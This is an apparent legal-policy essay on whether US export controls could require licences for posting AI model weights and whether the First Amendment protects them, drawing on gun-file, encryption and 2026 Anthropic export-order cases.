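Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged New Jersey's measures in court, and the two sides spent years arguing over which court should hear the case. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that the transfer was a mistake, but the New Jersey court refused to send the case back and dismissed it in 2023.

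In February 2026 the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) unanimously upheld the dismissal. The court covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but does not cover "purely functional code" that nobody writes or uses to express anything. To decide which kind a file is, a court should look at:

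- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what;
- what purpose the code serves;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison between source code and a musical score because, she reasoned, music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She thought code was more like aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as products, like a compass. The company had argued that its files were protected because they were information. Krause replied that the Supreme Court had never protected all information, and that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment.

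The court left open whether gun files are speech. The company's complaint listed about a dozen kinds of file, some of them plain text about gun laws, without explaining which ones New Jersey's law covered or what any of them expressed. The trial judge had invited the company to add these details, but it declined. Krause acknowledged that CAD and CAM files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, but she had too little information to go further. Because the complaint failed at this first step, the court did not consider whether the law was a prior restraint or what level of scrutiny applied. It rejected the argument that the law was too vague, because the law covers only files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts.

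Commentators disagree about whom the ruling helps. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, since the court agreed that code can be speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal commentary, describes the new test as an obstacle. The second view is more convincing for publishers, because *Junger* protects source code from the start, while the Third Circuit requires them to show first that their use of the code is expressive. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida applied the same test in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and refused temporary relief because the complaint contained too few facts.

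Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to resolve the conflict with *Junger*. Its lawyers argue that the files are "mere information stores", which do nothing until a person adds software, a machine, materials and judgement. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and it filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By 2 December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case. Defense Distributed also asked them to settle which court the case belongs in, and they could agree to hear the case on that question alone.

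## Could the Commerce Department change the rules to cover open weights?

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) probably allows the Commerce Department to change the rules to cover open weights. BIS wrote the exclusion for published material into its own regulations, and ECRA does not require it. BIS could therefore make an exception to the exclusion for weights, as it did for encryption software and gun files. Until it does, it has very little power over weights that are already public. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did not test this, because it covered two closed models and the government withdrew it before any court ruled.

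### Does ECRA protect published information?

ECRA requires the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. Like the EAR's definitions, those in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter are broad. They cover information "in tangible or intangible form" and exports "in any manner", and none excludes published information.

Congress protected published material in the emergency-powers law behind most sanctions. The Berman Amendment stops the President from using that law to restrict informational materials. ECRA's general grant of power has no equivalent limit.

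A developer could still argue that Congress accepted the published exclusion when it passed ECRA in 2018, because the exclusion was by then more than twenty years old and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restated it in 2016. But ECRA's definition of the EAR includes amendments that BIS makes after 2018, and the exclusion already had an exception for encryption when Congress passed the law. Even if Congress did accept the exclusion, it accepted one that BIS could narrow.

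ECRA does limit how BIS uses its power. Section 4811 of the U.S. Code lists the policies that export controls must serve, including these:

- The government should use controls only after full consideration of their economic impact, and only as far as necessary for national security or foreign policy.
- Officials must take into account the effect of controls on American leadership in science and technology.
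- Controls that the United States applies alone to items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and should be limited to protecting specific American interests.
- The system must be transparent, predictable and timely, and flexible enough to deal with new threats.

The section ends by allowing BIS to use its authority only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" on the list. That is hard to take literally because a rule that responds quickly to a new threat will often be unpredictable. None of the policies forbids a control on public information. The policy on foreign availability comes closest, and it would favour a rule for models with a specific dangerous ability over one for every large model.

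### The power over emerging technologies

Section 4817 gives BIS a more specific power over emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Officials from several agencies first identify the technologies, and BIS then controls their export. The U.S. Code requires the officials to take three factors into account:

1. how far foreign countries are developing the technology;
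2. how controls might affect its development in the United States;
3. how effective controls would be at limiting its spread to foreign countries.

They must also give the public a chance to comment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*, BIS stopped labelling technologies "emerging" or "foundational" because sorting them had sometimes delayed controls. BIS proposed to call them all "Section 1758" technologies, after the section number in the original Act, and to keep the three factors.

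The most important part of section 4817 for weights may be the exception in subsection (b)(4), which bars BIS from using this power on technology that the Berman Amendment protects. If weights are informational materials under that amendment, BIS would need another source of authority.

The Commerce Department could probably change the rules to cover open weights. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* notes that BIS has always been able to impose controls on its own for national security and foreign policy reasons. Using its general power, BIS would not have to analyse the three factors or invite comments, although the policies in section 4811 would still apply.

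### How much could courts review?

Courts could review such a change much less than they can review most federal rules. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section exempts BIS's work under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and judicial review. BIS could therefore amend section 734.7 with a notice that took effect the day it was published. The Ninth Circuit relied on the same exemption when it ruled against the states that challenged the transfer of gun files.

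A developer could still bring a constitutional claim. It could also argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its statute, but courts accept that argument only when an agency has clearly broken a specific limit. The general policies in section 4811 would be a poor basis for that argument, but the exception in section 4817(b)(4) would be a better one because it flatly forbids certain controls.

The exemption also doesn't cover civil penalties. A company fined for posting its weights without a licence could get ordinary judicial review, but it would have to risk the fine first. Cremean expects courts to uphold agencies' decisions on exports in general, and finds that Congress drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively.

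### What an exception for weights would have to say

If BIS only removed weights from the definition of "published", most developers would notice little change, because their weights would become EAR99 items. An effective control would need three provisions:

1. an exception in section 734.7 that keeps certain weights subject to the EAR after someone posts them;
2. an entry on the Commerce Control List, like the former 4E091, with a licence requirement;
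3. a definition that makes public posting an export, as BIS has for encryption software.

Without the third provision, a developer could argue that it only uploaded a file to an American server, and that the foreigners who downloaded it did the exporting.

The main clause might read:

> Paragraph (a) does not apply to the weights of a model that meets [the threshold], if a person first makes them available on the internet after [the date of the rule].

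The two existing exceptions are possible patterns.

| | Encryption software | Gun files | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides coverage | The type of cryptography, and whether the publisher has sent any notice required | Whether a machine can use the file to make a gun, frame or receiver | Training computation, or the results of tests |
| What the publisher must do | At most, send an email by the time of posting | Get a licence before posting | Get a licence, or notify BIS and wait |
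| Copies handed over offline within the United States | Not an export | Not covered | Probably not covered |

If developers emailed BIS only when they posted a model, BIS would learn about a dangerous one too late to stop its release. A rule based on the encryption exception would therefore need a waiting period before posting, during which BIS could test the model and object.

The threshold is the hardest part of the rule to write. BIS could go back to 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, which a developer can estimate before it releases a model. But the amount of computation doesn't measure what a model can do, and a developer might need much less of it to produce the same abilities a year later.

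A threshold based on test results would track the danger more closely. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes a rule that covers any model with a sensitive ability from one that covers only models that add to what adversaries can already do. Suppose BIS scores models from 0 to 100 on a test of hacking skill, and the best downloadable model scores 60. Two American developers want to post new models, one scoring 62 and the other 85. If BIS controls every model above 50, both developers need a licence, and so will nearly every later developer. If BIS controls only models that score well above the best published one, only the second developer needs a licence, and the requirement lapses once a foreign laboratory posts a model that scores 85.

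The second approach fits ECRA's policy on foreign availability better, but it is harder for BIS to apply because BIS would have to know what every leading open model in the world can do. Hoefer expects this burden to push agencies towards the broader rule. He also argues persuasively that a government that waits for proof may act too late, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. This argument for the broader rule is especially strong for open weights.

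Either way, testers would have to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because people who download weights can remove them. Hoefer reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models this way under agreements with the major laboratories. However, no published standard specifies which results lead to which restrictions.

### Which acts and whose models?

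The rule would most obviously target Act 1, the first posting. If it also defined "making available" as an export, it would cover Act 2, so an American host would have to remove a file that the developer had posted without a licence. BIS could limit the host's liability to cases in which it knew of the violation, as the State Department proposed for the arms rules in 2015.

The rule would also cover some of Act 3, such as copies that people abroad send to other countries, but BIS would rarely find out about them. Fine-tuned versions would need their own rule, such as the limit on additional training in 4E091. The rule would mostly not cover Act 4, since running a model at home is not an export.

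Without the date in the draft, the exception could bring weights that people have lawfully held and shared for years back under the EAR.

BIS would also have to decide whether the exception should cover foreign models, because the EAR can cover items in the United States wherever they were made. If the exception covered weights of any origin, an American host might need a licence to serve a Chinese model to a user in France, who could download the same file from China. If it covered only American models, it would burden American developers but not their main competitors in open weights.

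### How strong Chinese models affect the case

Those competitors also make it harder for BIS to justify an exception under section 4817's first factor, foreign development. The day after the Anthropic order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. By 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models. Singapore's national model and one from the United Arab Emirates both build on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family.

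These figures show how widely people use Chinese open models, but not how capable the models are, because OpenRouter's customers may choose a model for its low price. If an American company planned to release weights far more capable than any Chinese laboratory had published, the first factor would count much less against a control.

The second factor is the effect on American development. A licence requirement would slow American developers of open models and could lead people who build on their models to switch to Chinese ones. It would not affect closed models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the Anthropic order had already led foreign customers to see reliance on American AI as a risk. A narrow threshold would reduce the damage, since most open-weight models would stay below it.

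On the third factor, effectiveness, Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would achieve little, and that agencies have mostly declined to impose them for this reason. Her argument is strongest for models with close substitutes. Requiring a licence for a uniquely capable model could delay the spread of its abilities until another laboratory caught up, and a delay of some months might be worthwhile if defenders used the time to fix vulnerable software.

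BIS only has to consider the factors. All of them would weigh against a rule covering every large open model, but BIS could plausibly defend a rule for the rare American model that is well ahead of anything available abroad.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards against uses such as hacking. Amazon then told officials that someone had found a way around the safeguards. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model, according to a source cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

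On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS had used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, but those letters concerned particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter was much broader, requiring a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

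That included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the bypass had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein, however, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable.

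Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick relied on that risk. The risk is an odd basis for a ban that also covered a Canadian programmer or a British bank. The government could answer that a user anywhere might pass access on, but that reasoning would let BIS apply a rule about a few countries to the whole world whenever it chose.

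The second ground was section 4817(b)(1), which permits "interim controls" and gives as an example telling a person that a licence is required. That describes an "is informed" letter quite well. But the controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection with the three factors and the comment period. If officials must finish that process first, the letter was premature. If they can impose interim controls during the process, the letter has a better basis, although the process would still have to be under way.

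Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick about this in a letter on 18 June. They also asked whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same abilities. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

The government then eased the order in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), which ended the order after 18 days.

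### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. Its developers in Canada had lost access to the model. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company asked the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the government had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and the emergency-powers law. The company also argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud and that Fable was informational material.

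Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its law firm discussed the dismissal on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided whether the order was lawful. As in the later years of *Bernstein*, the government removed the restriction, so there was no longer a reason to sue.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

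The letter treated access to a model as an export of the model, even though a customer who sends Fable a question gets back an answer, not the weights.

The case against the government starts with BIS's earlier positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated the use of software in the cloud as a service, not an export, so long as the customer received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that when BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a "release" because it reveals nothing. The essay also points out that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it.

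The comparison with object code answers what may be the government's best argument, that a foreign laboratory could use access to a model to take the technology a piece at a time through distillation. In distillation, the laboratory asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the responses. The argument may be true of a laboratory that sends millions of questions, but the order also covered users it doesn't describe, such as a lawyer who asks for a contract summary.

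Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be "technology" under the EAR. Because the customer plainly receives the answer, this theory avoids the problem with "release". But it would justify controls on particular answers, or on a model whose filters fail to block such answers. To defend a ban on every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

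In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending on 30 June. Opponents of the order treat it as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill alone doesn't prove that, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency already has. Together with BIS's advisory opinions, though, it makes the government's position look weak.

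The bill would do little about open weights, because people who download a model and run it on their own computers are not accessing anything remotely. If an American cloud company ran an open-weight model for foreign customers, the bill could cover their use of the company's advanced chips. It would not cover the published weights, because they would still be outside the EAR and the bill covers only items inside it.

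### Could a letter stop an open-weight release?

When a foreigner downloads weights, the file itself leaves the country, so BIS would not need an argument about model answers or distillation. The obstacle is the exclusion for published material. Section 744.22(b) applies to items "subject to the EAR", which published weights are not, so a letter under that section cannot require a licence for weights that are already public. Anthropic had never published the weights of either model, so the Harvard essay seems wrong to suggest that the exclusion might have helped Anthropic too.

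Section 4817 authorises controls "under the Export Administration Regulations" (EAR), which exclude published technology until BIS amends them, so it does not offer an easy way to control published weights. Mayer Brown mentions another option, a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, which BIS uses for items that have no permanent place on the control list. A new entry alone would not bring published weights back under the EAR either.

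Suppose an American company plans to post its weights on Tuesday and receives a letter from BIS on Monday. The weights are still unpublished, so they are subject to the EAR, and BIS can require a licence to export them. BIS would also find the risk of diversion easier to show than it was for Fable, because a foreign intelligence service could download the file once it was posted. The letter would clearly stop the company from sending an advance copy to a partner in London or storing one on a server in Singapore.

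It is less clear whether BIS could forbid Tuesday's posting. The company would argue that posting the weights publishes them, so the EAR would not cover foreign downloads. BIS has never required approval for publication in general. When it wanted to require a licence for posting encryption software or gun files, it wrote exceptions into section 734.7, which it would not have needed if the ordinary rules already covered posting. The government would reply that the weights were still controlled when the company decided to release them worldwide, and that violating a licence requirement on a large scale does not remove it.

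The company has the better argument on the current text, but relying on it would be risky because a wilful violation of ECRA can bring up to twenty years in prison. Anthropic disagreed with the order it received but still complied within hours. BIS could also remove the doubt by amending section 734.7 on Monday night.

A letter that arrived on Wednesday would be too late. BIS could ask the company to take the file down, but the current EAR would not require the company to comply.

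The government may not need a letter to delay a release. Mayer Brown reports that on the day the government eased the Anthropic order, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A developer of open weights might agree to a similar delay, especially after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### Rules on what Americans may do

Section 744.6 of the EAR regulates the activities of "US persons" even when they involve no item subject to the EAR. They need a licence to support certain foreign programmes, including work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, or to support military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Support includes providing a service that the person knows may assist one of these programmes or users. The authority comes from ECRA, which requires the President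 to control the activities of US persons relating to specific listed subjects.

An American engineer who helps a Chinese military intelligence unit install and fine-tune an open-weight model would need a licence, even if the unit had downloaded the weights lawfully. The exclusion for published material would not exempt the engineer, because BIS would be regulating the engineer's work rather than the weights.

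Section 744.6 is much harder to apply to a developer that posts weights for everyone. The developer may think it likely that some military unit will download them, but it has not agreed to help anyone in particular. If that expectation were enough, publishing a chemistry textbook could count as supporting a weapons programme.

BIS could try to get round this with another kind of letter, under section 744.6(c), which lets it inform a US person that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" prohibited support. Such a letter might cover posting a particular model, or even a host's decision to keep offering it. This is the only existing power that could plausibly apply to weights after their release. But using it this way would stretch a rule about assisting specific programmes to cover publication to the whole world, and would let BIS almost nullify the published exclusion whenever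 it chose to send a letter.

The section also covers only Americans, companies organised under US law and people in the United States, so a foreign host with no American staff could keep serving the file.

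## Would the First Amendment protect the release of weights?

No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects people who post model weights. If BIS required a licence only for models with seriously dangerous abilities, courts would probably accept its reasons, because they have let the government restrict files for what they do even when the files are also speech. BIS's procedures would be easier to challenge, because ECRA prevents courts from reviewing most licensing decisions.

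Two rulings in 2026 came close to the question. The Third Circuit set out a test for computer code in the New Jersey gun-file case but did not discuss weights. In August, federal judge Rita Lin rejected the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, says the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. EFF and its allies saw this as punishment for the company's public position, which is a different issue from whether a model is speech.

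### Speech, a tool for speech, or conduct

A court could view the posting of weights in three ways:

- It could be speech, if the developer tells other people something by posting the file, as an author does by publishing a book. The court would then apply strict or intermediate scrutiny to the restriction.
- It could be the supply of a tool for speech. On this view the file carries no message of its own, but people use it to write, translate or find information. Courts usually apply something like intermediate scrutiny to limits on such tools.
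- It could be conduct, like shipping a machine, which the First Amendment normally does not cover.

The answer may differ from one release to another. The Third Circuit asks how people use the particular code, so a research group's experimental model might get more protection than a company's chatbot.

### Can people read weights?

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech because people do not use them to express ideas to one another. He compares the source code for a toy model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell from the list of numbers what the model would do. A real model has billions of these numbers, and developers share them so that computers can run the model. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise concludes that sharing weights is conduct.

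In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that nobody writes weights either. They argue that weights would nearly always fail a Supreme Court test for expressive conduct, which asks whether a person meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it. However, the Court has not always required a clear message. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a parade, it pointed out that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings.

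Opponents of protection often compare weights to object code. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) makes this comparison and says the *Bernstein* panel denied protection to object code. But the panel expressed no opinion on object code, and the Second Circuit later presumed that the First Amendment covered it. The comparison therefore helps the government less than it seems to.

Kerr's padlock objection is a better argument. The Third Circuit adopted his reasoning in February 2026, along with his example that robbing a bank would be a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. In that court, at least, a developer could not win just by showing that researchers learn from weights.

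First Amendment protection depends more on whether a person uses the weights to tell other people something than on whether people can understand them. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal calculations represent. When Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote in 2024, leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Better methods would weaken the claim that people cannot understand weights, but that would not by itself make the weights a message. Biologists can read much of a genome, and it is still not a message from anyone.

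A researcher might hide a flaw in a small model and post the weights with a paper claiming that current methods cannot find it. Other researchers would then examine the weights to check her claim, much as cryptographers test a method by studying its source code. Under the Third Circuit's test, she would have a fairly good case that posting the weights was expressive, while a company that posts a chatbot for people to run would have a weaker case.

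The government may not want to rely too heavily on the argument that weights are unreadable. At a hearing in Anthropic's case in July 2026, Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department could not evaluate them like physical hardware. That description supports the view that weights are not speech, but it would be awkward for the government if it had to defend a licensing system that relied on officials to judge what a model can do.

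### Are language models compilations of speech?

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for protection. Paradis separates the algorithms that run a model from its weights, which he regards as data. Algorithms are instructions, and courts often apply only intermediate scrutiny to limits on sharing instructions. A language model's weights, by contrast, represent a huge collection of human writing that its developers selected. Paradis therefore considers them "pure speech" and would apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict their size, development or distribution. He does not extend the argument to models of other things, such as protein folding.

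Paradis relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even if algorithms do much of the curating. He sees no reason to treat the selection of training data differently. His example is two imaginary models, one trained on Fox News transcripts and the other on MSNBC transcripts, which would answer political questions very differently.

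The comparison with *NetChoice* has a weakness. Social media users see posts that the company chose, but people who download weights get a file that can produce new text, most of which nobody selected, rather than the training texts themselves. Salib and his co-authors give the example of ChatGPT describing the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing.

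Paradis has a good reply to the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD either, yet the First Amendment protects the music. He concedes that a language model transforms its source material far more than a CD does, but he finds no rule in the case law that makes this difference matter. The difference weakens his analogy more than he acknowledges. It is much harder to say whose expression a model's weights hold than whose expression a CD holds, because a CD player recovers the song that the musicians recorded.

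The Fox News example does show that some rules about weights would be unconstitutional. If BIS licensed one of the two models and refused the other because of its politics, it would be discriminating against a viewpoint. A rule about a model's ability to break into computers does not depend on the developer's editorial choices in that way.

### Weights as scientific data

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led a joint comment to the NTIA in 2024. They warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". They relied on court decisions that treat source code as speech. In a separate comment, CDT (2024) wrote that the government might need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

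The argument that weights are protected as scientific information does not depend on whether people can read them. Few people can learn anything from the raw output of a seismograph, but a government that stopped geologists from publishing it would face a serious First Amendment challenge. Weights are also, in a sense, a compressed record of patterns in the training data.

Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer perform a task, and only rarely as a description of the world. That is true of most downloads, but some scientific data is used the same way. Forecasters feed weather agencies' published measurements straight into their computers, and few people would say that this use alone removes the measurements' First Amendment protection.

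Whether the First Amendment protects data as such is also uncertain. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned records of doctors' prescriptions, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. The Third Circuit reads this as a passing remark. It says the Supreme Court assumed that the records might be a mere commodity and struck down the law because the state wanted to suppress certain marketing messages. Even if weights are data, judges in the Third Circuit would still ask what the data is for.

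In its Supreme Court petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expressiveness. A ruling for the company would help developers of open-weight models, but they would still have to show that weights communicate something.

### What people lose when they cannot download a model

Even if weights are not speech, people use them to produce and receive it. The Supreme Court has protected tools that are used for speech but are not speech themselves. In 1983, it struck down Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

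Salib argues in a law review article that a chatbot's answer is neither its developer's speech nor its user's, but that the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates listening or the use of loudspeakers. Mark and Scher go further and expect courts to treat text that people create with a model as those people's own amplified speech, and to protect it.

Rozenshtein argues that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even if the object code on the disc is not speech, because people have a right to play the game. But he thinks this right seldom extends to weights, since most people use AI systems through the cloud and don't need a copy of the weights.

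Cloud access is not always a good substitute for having the weights. The company running the model can see what users write, and it can change the model or withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. Researchers who want to examine or alter a model's internal calculations need the weights. EFF argues that freedom of expression requires access to the best tools, and that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns as the old restrictions on encryption.

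The argument that people use models to write and learn is probably the most useful one for developers, because it does not depend on anyone being able to read the weights. But it supports intermediate scrutiny at most, and it is weak against a narrow rule. If a licence requirement covered only the two most dangerous models of the year, people could still write and learn with hundreds of others.

### How a court upheld a ban on posting code

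Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in such programs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, presumed that his source code and object code were both speech but still upheld the ban.

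The Third Circuit's 2026 opinion gives a useful account of the reasoning. The *Corley* court asked who was communicating with whom:

- A programmer who gives commands to a computer is never speaking in the constitutional sense.
- A programmer may communicate with an ordinary user through a program, but not merely because the user has to press a button to start it.
- A programmer who shares code with another programmer can convey information that the recipient understands, and this was why the court presumed that Corley's code was speech.

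The court then applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress had banned the program for its ability to make a computer unlock a disc, not for what programmers might learn from its code.

The same reasoning could apply to a model that can break into computer networks. A court could accept that researchers learn from its weights and still let the government restrict them because of what happens when a computer runs them. Other courts have ruled for the government. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which an engineer was charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. The engineer argued that code is speech, but the trial court upheld the indictment.

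*Corley* helps the government less when the danger lies in answers that people read. The ban on Corley's program did not depend on what anyone said. If the government restricts weights because the model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it comes close to restricting the explanation. Salib would reply that the explanation is nobody's speech. Barthold (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI and the First Amendment*, arguing that AI output is speech and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what answers AI may give.

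### One licence requirement under three tests

Suppose BIS amends section 734.7 to require a licence before anyone posts the weights of a model that scores above a set limit on either of two tests with its safeguards removed. One test measures whether the model can break into a well-defended computer network on its own. The other measures how much its written answers help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A developer's model exceeds both limits, BIS refuses a licence, and the developer sues.

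The table compares the probable results with those for a simpler rule based on training computation.

| Test that the court applies | Licence for models with dangerous test scores | Licence for all models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| None, because posting weights is conduct | Government wins | Government wins |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Government probably wins | Uncertain |
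| Strict scrutiny | Government might win with strong evidence | Government probably loses |

If posting weights is only conduct, the government needs little more than a reasonable purpose to restrict it. Officials still could not use the restriction to punish opinions. If they refused a company permission because it had publicly criticised the government, the company could challenge the refusal whatever the legal status of weights. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that a law against AI systems criticising the government would be unconstitutional.

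Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing attacks on computer networks and the spread of biological weapons would clearly be an important enough interest. In Lawfare, the three professors note that courts have accepted much less important interests, such as preventing petty crime. They were defending SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

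BIS would also have to show that the rule did not burden much more speech than necessary. If twenty American models a year exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations and tests found dangerous abilities in two of them, the rule based on computation would make developers seek permission to post the eighteen harmless models, while the rule based on tests would not. The professors give examples of rules that would fail, such as one under which officials reject every safety certificate without reading it. But a rule would not be invalid merely because no developer could yet meet a reasonable standard. They compare such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies.

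The more precise rule has a legal disadvantage, though. Its biology test measures what a model tells people, which a count of training operations does not. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny to the part of the rule about biological weapons and intermediate scrutiny to the part about hacking. Mark and Scher accept that safety tests based on text could lead to strict scrutiny.

Under strict scrutiny, the government would need evidence that the model adds something dangerous to what people can already find in textbooks. It would also have to explain why milder measures, such as removing material on dangerous viruses from the training data, would not work. Mark and Scher point out that the rule does not have to be perfect. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for donations.

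Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court upheld a ban on material support for terrorist organisations, even against people who wanted to teach two such groups to settle disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. This helps BIS, since the harm from a new model is also partly a prediction. But the ban covered only support coordinated with a listed group and left people free to speak independently. A developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone, so *Holder* is weaker support for a licence requirement than they suggest.

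Paradis thinks that strict scrutiny would still allow some regulation, because the government has sometimes won national security cases under it. The choice of test would matter most for broad rules and for narrow rules that the government could not support with evidence.

### Would a licence requirement be a prior restraint?

If posting weights is speech, requiring permission to post them is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish two forms. An order that forbids a particular publication is a "classic" prior restraint, which the government can justify only by proving that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A licensing system is an "administrative" prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has the right safeguards.

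The government has very rarely met the first standard. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a trial judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but no appeals court ruled on the order. An "is informed" letter telling one company not to post one model would look more like the order in *Progressive* than like a general licensing system, so BIS would be safer with a published rule.

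In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in parks, the Supreme Court held that *Freedman*'s procedural requirements do not apply to a permit system that ignores the content of speech. Mark and Scher conclude that such a content-neutral system would need no procedural safeguards at all. That goes a little too far, because the Court still expected standards clear enough for judges to review officials' decisions. BIS also could not be sure that a court would consider its tests content-neutral.

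### What safeguards would it need?

Mark and Scher list four safeguards for a licensing system that restrains speech. Each comes from a Supreme Court case.

| Safeguard | Case | What a rule on weights would need |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969) | Published tests, scores and grounds for refusal |
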